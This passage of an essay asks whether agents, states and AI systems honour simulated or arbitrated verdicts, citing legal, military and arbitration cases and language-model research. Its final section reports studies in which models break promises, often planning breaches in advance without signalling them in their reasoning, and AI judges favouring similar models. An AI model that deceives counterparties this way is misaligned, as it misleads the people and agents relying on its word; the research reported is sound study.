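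Listing one's own weaknesses is more promising, as the table shows. But students also read in the instructions, which Stark and Milyavsky reproduce in full, that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Some students may have adjusted their answers for that difference without changing their minds about the case. Stark and Milyavsky gave revised instructions to half of 468 law students. These reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the award but not in their views of what was fair. Stark and Milyavsky also report that other researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit among practising lawyers working on real cases.

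Real litigants often refuse settlements they should have taken. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study by Randall Kiser and colleagues of about 2,000 civil trials in California. In 61% of them, the plaintiff had rejected an offer that was better than the result at trial, by an average of $43,100. Defendants made the equivalent mistake in only 24% of cases, but it cost them an average of $1.14 million. Because the study covers only cases in which negotiations had failed, it exaggerates how often litigants in general misjudge their chances. It does show that both sides make expensive mistakes, even with professional advice.

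A and B may not share human psychology, but they will often act for people. If A's owner sees a verdict against A, sincerely believes the simulator was wrong, and can order A to fight, the owner's bias can still undo the settlement even if A has no bias. A commitment that binds only A would not prevent this.

### Overconfidence before a fight

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues asked volunteers playing national leaders in a simulated conflict how well they expected to do. On average, players expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Overconfidence and attacks were both more common among men. Players with more testosterone expected more success, but this relationship did not hold within either sex, so the experiment can't separate the effect of testosterone from that of other differences between men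 and women.

The players in this experiment were overconfident about a simulation. A and B could be too, if each agrees to a simulated war because it expects to win. But someone who expects to win a game may still accept defeat, so the experiment is better evidence that the loser would be disappointed than that it would renege.

Professionals make similar mistakes. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. Ninety-six percent of the officials would have done better by making every judgment less certain.

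Suppose an official who is equally miscalibrated about war gives A a 90% chance of winning when its real chance is 58%. If fighting costs A 0.05, the official thinks fighting is worth 0.85 when it is really worth 0.53, and so advises A to reject a share of 0.60 that it should accept. Excessive certainty can also make A too ready to give in. If the official were 90% sure of defeat, A might accept a share of 0.10 although its real chance of winning was 42%.

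Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they were too willing to believe statements were true. He suggests that this may contribute to mutual optimism in war, since each side may be too ready to believe its plan will succeed. However, his data come from surveys that asked for intuitive answers. He notes that an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident, so an organisation that reviews its estimates may do better than its members do alone.

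Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. Developers could do far more for an AI agent by testing it on thousands of questions with known answers and correcting its probabilities. But good results would show only that the agent was calibrated on those questions. It might still be overconfident about a new kind of war, as people are about legal cases they have just joined.

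Developers might also have reasons to keep an overconfident agent. In *Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011), Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman simulated competing states and found that overconfidence could be an advantage. Overconfident states fought more often and sometimes lost, but they also took opportunities that states with a more accurate view of their own strength passed up. If developers repeatedly keep the agents that win the most resources, they could unintentionally end up with agents that overestimate their own strength.

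### When an algorithm decides against someone

People may also judge a model by whether it favours them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) tested this with an algorithm that made favourable or unfavourable decisions about the participants. Those who received a favourable decision rated the algorithm as fairer, and this effect was larger than the effect of learning that the algorithm was biased against particular groups, although a neutral judge ought to care a great deal about such bias.

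Researchers now design experiments to avoid this effect. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked people to assess the fairness of a credit-rating system without telling them whether any particular decision applied to them. A and B could copy this by deciding what counts as a fault in the simulator before they see the verdict.

These ratings are the most direct experimental support described here for the view that the predicted loser will dispute the verdict, because people gave them after learning the result. But the winners' ratings also depended on the result. If B praises the simulator after a verdict of 0.30 for A, its praise deserves no more trust than A's complaint. The participants also had no means of fighting, and calling a decision unfair is much easier than going to war over it. The argument that rational losers reject a properly corrected verdict no more often than winners do is about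 fighting, not complaints.

### Territorial rulings that states obey

States are closer to A and B in that no court can force them to give up land, but they usually carry out international rulings on territory, sometimes after years of delay.

In 1994, the International Court of Justice awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a desert region that Libya had occupied for about two decades. The two countries had fought over it, and Libya was much richer, but it withdrew within four months, with United Nations observers present. Nigeria took longer to comply when the same court awarded the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon in 2002. It at first refused to accept the ruling, then agreed to leave in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008. A count of compliance made in 2005 would have listed Nigeria as disobeying a ruling that it later obeyed.

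The choice of cases also biases any compliance rate. Governments often avoid courts when they know they couldn't accept a loss. Suppose there are 100 disputes. In 40, both states would honour any ruling, and in the other 60, one state would reject a loss. If the states bring all of the first 40 to court but only ten of the other 60, and each side loses half the time, states will reject five of the 50 rulings, a compliance rate of 90%. If all 100 disputes went to court, the rate would be 70%.

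This bias matters less if agents also choose freely whether to sign a simulated settlement, since they too would be a selected group. But the selection may work differently, because a government that goes to court risks embarrassment at home if it later refuses to obey, while an agent that nobody will punish for reneging has little reason not to sign.

Another difference is that a court decides who has the better legal claim, often on the basis of old treaties and maps, while a simulator estimates who would win a war. A ruling can therefore give a strong state much less than it could take by force, which an accurate simulation in the share form never does. This should give A and B less reason to reject a verdict they believe than states have to reject a ruling they believe. But a state can accept a ruling as good law without admitting weakness.

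### Three awards that the loser rejected

Argentina and Chile both claimed three islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel. In 1971 they agreed to arbitration by five judges who had served on the International Court of Justice. The award, announced in 1977, gave all three to Chile, and Argentina declared it null in January 1978. Argentina accused the judges of distorting its arguments, ruling on matters outside the case, contradicting themselves, making geographical and historical errors, and weighing the evidence unfairly.

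Most of these are claims that the model was wrong. Argentina then prepared to seize islands by force in December 1978, but called off the operation at the last moment after Pope John Paul II offered to mediate. After six years of mediation, a 1984 treaty left the islands with Chile but gave Argentina better terms at sea than it had feared. Argentina had reopened the bargaining by rejecting the award, much as A can by rejecting a verdict, but it risked a war that both countries wanted to avoid. Its government had also changed, from the military junta that rejected the award to an elected president who accepted the settlement after voters backed it in a referendum.

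Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in 1998 after fighting broke out around the town of Badme, and tens of thousands of people died. The peace agreement of December 2000 created a boundary commission whose decision was to be final and binding. The commission announced the border in April 2002, and Ethiopia welcomed the decision until it became clear that Badme would be in Eritrea. In September 2003, Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, wrote to the United Nations that the decision was illegal, unjust and irresponsible. Ethiopia objected that the line would divide communities and asked for talks about changing it.

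Ethiopia could renege without attacking anyone, because its forces already held Badme. Eritrea could either tolerate this or start another war with a larger country that had beaten it in 2000. The two armies faced each other for years, with occasional clashes. In 2018, a new Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, announced that his country would accept the decision in full, and the two governments declared the war over.

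The survival band is based on the assumption that an agent that rejects the verdict must bear the losses of a fight. If A already holds the prize, it can reject the verdict by doing nothing, and B has to decide whether to fight. A simulated settlement is therefore safer if a third party holds the prize, or if each agent gives up control of it before the simulation runs.

Venezuela's case shows that acceptance may not last. In 1899, a tribunal in Paris gave most of a large disputed territory west of the Essequibo River to Britain, whose colony later became Guyana. Venezuela helped mark the new border and accepted it for decades. In 1949, a journal published a memorandum by Severo Mallet-Prevost, a recently deceased American lawyer who had represented Venezuela. He alleged that the tribunal's Russian president had pressed the other arbitrators into a political deal. Venezuela told the United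 Nations in 1962 that it no longer recognised the award.

Guyana took the matter to the International Court of Justice in 2018, and the court decided in 2020 that it could rule on whether the award was valid. Venezuela held a referendum in December 2023, and its government reported overwhelming support for the country's claim to the territory, which makes up about two thirds of Guyana.

Venezuela mainly objects that the arbitrators colluded, not that they made an honest mistake. A and B would allow this kind of objection if they agreed to void a verdict only for proven tampering. But without a deadline, such an exception can keep a settlement uncertain for a very long time. By 1949, everyone who could have answered the accusation was dead. Software agents could avoid some of this difficulty by keeping a complete record of the simulation and setting a deadline for claims of tampering.

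All three countries had agreed beforehand to accept the result, so an advance promise doesn't guarantee compliance if nobody can enforce it. The cases also fit the view that losers dispute verdicts, although many losers have complied. The cases apply to AI agents that have only signed a document, but not to agents that have given up control of their forces.

### Expert decisions and manifest error in English law

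Companies often agree in their contracts that an expert, such as a surveyor or an accountant, will decide a price or test the quality of goods, and that the decision will be final and binding. English courts generally hold them to that agreement even if the expert was wrong.

In *Campbell v Edwards* (1976), a tenant who wanted to leave her flat had to offer the lease back to her landlord at a price fixed by a surveyor they had both chosen. The surveyor valued it at £10,000. The landlord then obtained two independent valuations, of £3,500 and £1,250. The Court of Appeal still held him to the original figure, because he had agreed to be bound by the surveyor's valuation and there was no fraud or collusion.

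Many contracts add that the decision binds the parties unless it contains a "manifest error". In the leading case, *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), which concerned a cargo of gasoil, the Court of Appeal limited the phrase to blunders so obvious, and so obviously able to affect the result, that nobody could reasonably disagree about them. This excludes mistakes that take a long argument between experts to establish.

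The buyer in that case won on a different ground. The contract required the inspector to measure the oil's density by a particular method, but the inspector used a more modern and accurate one. The court held that the result didn't bind the parties, whether or not the change of method had affected it, because they had agreed to accept the result of a different test.

Applied to a simulated settlement, these rules would treat A's possible objections very differently:

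| A's objection | Likely result under the English approach |
|---|---|
| The simulator gives too little weight to drones | The verdict stands |
| Two respected experts would have given A 0.45 instead of 0.30 | The verdict stands |
| The operator entered the drones' range in miles where the program expected kilometres | The verdict falls if the mistake is beyond dispute and could clearly affect the result |
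| The operator ran a newer and better version than the one the agents had agreed on | The verdict falls |

This comes close to strict binding, and its exceptions are fairly easy to check. A has little to gain from a doubtful objection because it fails by definition. But most real errors would stand, including large ones that experts could disagree about. Errors on questions that no test can settle, such as how closely a test range resembles a war, would all stand.

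The UK Supreme Court found a compromise in *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings v Blacks Outdoor Retail* (2023). The lease made the landlord's certificate of service charges conclusive unless it contained a manifest or mathematical error or was fraudulent. The landlord demanded more than £400,000, and the tenant objected that many of the costs weren't its responsibility. The court decided that the tenant had to pay at once but could later sue to recover anything it hadn't owed.

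A and B could use the same rule if the prize is money or computing time, which the winner can return. The rule would work less well for territory or weapons, because once A has handed over a fortress, A has less power to demand it back, and B knows this.

English contract law is the clearest support for the view that a prior commitment settles the dispute. The landlord in *Campbell v Edwards* almost certainly still believed the surveyor was wrong, but he had to pay anyway. This precedent applies well to agents that trade or negotiate for companies under a working legal system, because a court can seize the companies' assets, but poorly to agents that control armies, because their owners may not be subject to any court.

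## What present AI systems do when they disagree

No published experiment appears to have given two AI agents a simulated verdict and recorded whether the loser honoured it. The closest evidence comes from language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents. Researchers have measured how similar different models' beliefs are, whether models change their minds when they argue, how they rate their own chances in a contest, and how often they do what they said they would. None of these experiments required an agent to give up something valuable because a simulation had predicted its defeat.

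### Whether models start from similar beliefs

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal et al., 2026) asked models from seven developers to forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off, and their forecasts were very similar. For the same match under the same conditions, the probabilities from pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.943. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical, was 0.0044. If the models had very different priors, as Clifton warns separately built agents might, their forecasts should have differed more.

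By my calculation, a divergence of that size means a gap of eight or nine percentage points in an even two-sided contest. If A and B were that far apart and each stood to lose 0.05 by fighting, some division would satisfy both, but the survival band would be only one or two points wide, so most verdicts would fail. Models that look almost identical in a forecasting study can therefore still differ enough to lead to a fight.

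Football is also an easy case, because anyone can look up past results, and in half of the forecasts the models could search the web for news and betting odds. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found more disagreement in other forecasts. Its models received identical market data and news but weighed them differently, and their forecasts generally diverged a good deal. Two versions of Llama 4 were further apart than almost any other pair.

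Agents will probably have little direct experience of the conflict they must predict, so forecasts of new events are more relevant. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared four Claude models and two Qwen models on more than 1,100 events from before their training data ended and a similar number from afterwards. The average correlation between two models' squared errors rose from 0.42 on the older events to 0.62 on the newer ones. For pairs that combined a Claude model with a Qwen model, it rose from 0.32 to 0.53. One likely reason is that models produce similar cautious estimates when they have little information. If two models give every unlikely event a 20% chance, both will make small errors when an event doesn't happen and large ones when it does.

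Some correlations of this kind exaggerate how alike the models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But each error is a forecast minus the actual outcome, so any two models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0.3 and 0.7 would have errors correlated at about 0.95. A more convincing sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

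Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because two models can choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

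Some questions have a wrong answer that almost every model is likely to give, which could explain part of this agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this in comparing 38 models on ten benchmarks, and still found more shared failure than chance would produce. The paper also measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing their texts together, since shared patterns make the combined file smaller. The excess of shared failures was about half as large among the least similar pairs as among the most similar ones. Developers who want an independent check on a simulator could therefore choose a model by measuring how much it differs from the others, instead of relying on who made it.

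### How shared errors affect a verdict

Suppose A's real chance of winning is 0.42, but A, B and the simulator all underrate drones. The simulator puts A's chance at 0.30, and both agents believe it. The settlement holds because they share the error, although A receives 0.12 less than its strength would justify. If A later tests its drones in secret and discovers the mistake, a settlement that looked secure can fail.

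Shared errors also make it hard to find a fault in the simulator before the agents sign. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on questions about the Colombian legal system. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. If A and B asked fifteen models to audit the simulator, the majority could outvote the one that had found the error.

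An AI examiner might not be neutral either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as an answer key overstates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. An examiner from B's developer may therefore share the mistake that A is complaining about.

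### Whether models converge when they exchange beliefs

The theorems about agreement assume that each agent's probabilities come from a coherent prior. Language models' stated probabilities don't quite meet that condition. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions. On 48 occasions, a bettor could have used inconsistencies among the stated probabilities to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit, worth at least 0.1% of the stakes. The profit reached 1% on only six. Errors this small would rarely cause a fight by themselves, but they mean that a proof about ideal reasoners doesn't automatically apply to language models. *TRACE* (2026) calls the use of Aumann's theorem for debates between language models "a modeling assumption, not a theorem".

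Like Alice and Bob with their dice, agents can agree on a number without sharing what they know. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) measured how much this matters with Qwen and Gemma models. In each of 60 cases, one agent knew what a customer's order required, another knew a product's specifications, and the question was whether the two matched. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while passing the underlying facts to a single model gave it in all 60. The Qwen models calculated their individual probabilities perfectly, so their errors all came from exchanging probabilities instead of facts. Probabilities were enough in another task, where several sensors gave independent readings of the same machine. A should therefore give B the reasons for its 0.40 whenever it can without exposing a secret.

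Some models also seem to hold on to a belief they haven't stated. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) reports 90 discussions, across three different models, in which three copies of the same model discussed a medical diagnosis over five rounds. If each copy only moved towards its neighbour's estimate, no probability could leave the range in which the copies started. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease often rose above that range. People with separate evidence can have good reason to go beyond their starting range, but these copies had all seen the same symptoms.

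Pokharel and Dantu attribute the Llama results to a hidden anchor, a fixed belief that pulls on the model in every round. For Llama, a formula with an anchor predicted new discussions much better than simple averaging did. For gpt-oss-20b, another of the models, adding an anchor made the predictions worse. So whether repeated exchange brings agents closer to agreement may depend on which models they use. An agent with a strong anchor would behave much like one with a different prior.

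*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found that newer models also rarely changed their positions. It tested several versions of GPT-5.6 and two models from other developers, in groups of two or three that debated 50 political and social questions. At the end, a model's chosen answer matched its original one in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group. Models have less reason to change their minds about opinions than about the odds of a war, so these figures probably overstate how stubborn A and B would be.

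Instructions had far more effect on what the models said about each other's arguments. Models told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with only 10% to 19% for models told to be hostile. B would therefore learn little from A's protests without knowing what A's developer had told it to do. A developer that wanted better terms could instruct its agent to object to every verdict, and the agent might do so without changing its estimate of the odds.

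Even when models converge, they may not get closer to the truth. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats each model in a debate as a Bayesian that updates on its neighbours' answers. Under that assumption, average accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall from one round to the next. A and B could therefore agree on a verdict without becoming any more likely to have the odds right.

### Whether models overrate their own side

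*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of mutual optimism. It reports 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, these estimates should average 50%, but they averaged 73% at first and rose to 83% after the models heard their opponents' arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates above 75%.

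Prasad and Nguyen repeated the experiment with copies of the same model on both sides, which rules out a weaker opponent as the reason for a model's confidence. They also told the copies that each had exactly a 50% chance of winning, and separately asked models to consider how their opponents could win.

The last column of the table applies the survival band to these figures. When each side puts its own chance of winning at q, a division can satisfy both only if their combined cost of fighting is at least 2q − 1.

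| Debate | Confidence after the first speech | Confidence after the last speech | Combined cost needed for any peaceful division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 73% | 83% | 0.67 |
| Copies of one model | 64% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Copies that knew their odds were even | 50% | 57% | 0.14 |
| Models asked to consider how they could lose | 67% | 70% | 0.40 |

With this much confidence about a war, two different models would fight unless the fighting destroyed two thirds of the prize. Even the copies that knew their odds were equal would fight if it destroyed only a tenth. They accepted the 50% figure at first, then drifted away from it as they argued. A and B might also drift away from a verdict they had accepted if they spent a long time debating whether it was fair.

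A model's confidence in a debate may be a poor guide to its confidence about a war. A model writes its own speeches and may rate them highly, and the AI judges in this experiment often disagreed about who had won. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Human college debaters are overconfident too, and put their chances of winning at 65% on average in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite.

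Models do much better when they predict a contest between other parties. In the World Cup experiment, the seven models' average probabilities broadly matched how often each result occurred, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's forecasts shortly before kick-off were about as accurate as the bookmakers' odds. These models were newer and the task was different, so taking a side isn't necessarily what made the debaters overconfident. But the contrast is another reason to let a copy that doesn't know which side it's on estimate the odds.

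### Whether models keep promises that turn against them

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played six standard games in which each player announces an action and then chooses one in private. In one game, diners split the bill equally, so each has a reason to promise to order a cheap dish and then order an expensive one. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases. In the games with only two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to profit by breaking a promise. Most of the models usually gave no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

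The experimenters had assigned those promises, so the models might have felt less bound by them than by their own. In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it did 61.9% of the time in a game where one player has to accept a loss for everyone's benefit. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across the games.

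Some broken announcements did no harm. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. But the announcements were still useless for predicting what an agent would do. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had privately planned more than 90% of the breaches before announcing anything. An agent that behaved this way in a simulated settlement would sign intending to renege if it lost.

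Repetition sometimes made agents more likely to keep their word. In the restaurant game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Two companies' agents that settle small disputes every week might learn to keep their word in a similar way. Agents in a single dispute over a large prize couldn't learn from earlier rounds, so the first round is a better comparison for them.

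The results for mixed groups are more worrying for agents from different developers. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. If A's developer has trained it to honour a signature and B's developer hasn't, A will pay whenever it loses but may not collect when it wins.

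The board game Diplomacy is closer to a real conflict, because a player's position can change between making a promise and having to keep it. Players command rival European powers and negotiate alliances they are free to betray. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), AI judges tracked the promises language models made over eight games per model. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. Promises to support another player or join an attack were among the most often broken. These figures are preliminary and include failures to act, so some of the broken promises may reflect forgetfulness or poor play rather than betrayal.

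All of these experiments used games in which nobody enforced promises and players often gained by breaking them. The results are good evidence against relying on a signature alone, but they don't show how models would behave if breaking a promise meant forfeiting a deposit, or if they had handed their forces to a program that would carry out the verdict.

### How models reason about commitments

An agent also has to understand a simulated settlement well enough to opt for one. DiGiovanni reports in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda that current models are "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. This impression comes from using the models for research, not from measurement, and the models do help with some tasks.

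The Center plans evaluations of where this reasoning goes wrong. Some will test whether models endorse commitments that could rule out a safe Pareto improvement later, such as an unconditional promise never to accept less than half. Others will test whether models fail to suggest such an improvement when it would clearly help, misunderstand what one is, or treat an open question as settled. The Center also wants to know whether models will look for relevant information before making a binding high-stakes decision.

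The tests will start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. Later tests may use more elaborate simulations, including a version of Diplomacy. The Center also hopes to show that simple measures, such as giving a model reading material on the subject, lead to better decisions. It expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts. It is also unsure how well results from current models will apply to future ones.

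These evaluations mostly concern what happens before a conflict. Even if they show that a model would wisely agree to a simulated war, the model might still reject the result if it lost.

### What greater capability may change

Stronger models may be less overconfident and make better use of shared evidence. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, a model was given a full table of 1,024 items and had to find an entry in it. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with a limited allowance for reasoning, and all 25 with eight times as much. Some disputes between present models may similarly come from calculation errors that a stronger model would avoid.

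Making agents more capable won't remove the incentive to renege. If A is right that it would gain by fighting, a more capable A has the same reason to fight and may notice it sooner. B will also still suspect that A is bluffing, because a more capable agent can bluff better.

Agents trained by different developers could have fewer honest disputes about the odds as they become more accurate, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. But developers will still give their agents different goals, private data and instructions about when to keep a promise, which could cause disputes. A developer may even prefer an agent that other agents expect to fight.

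To test these possibilities separately, researchers could give two agents the same evidence and verdict, then vary how much they would lose by fighting and whether the losing agent forfeits a deposit if it reneges. If stronger models rejected fewer verdicts when fighting was clearly a mistake, but just as many when fighting would benefit them, the remaining problem would be incentives. If they also rejected verdicts when the deposit made fighting a clear loss, poor judgment would still be part of the problem.
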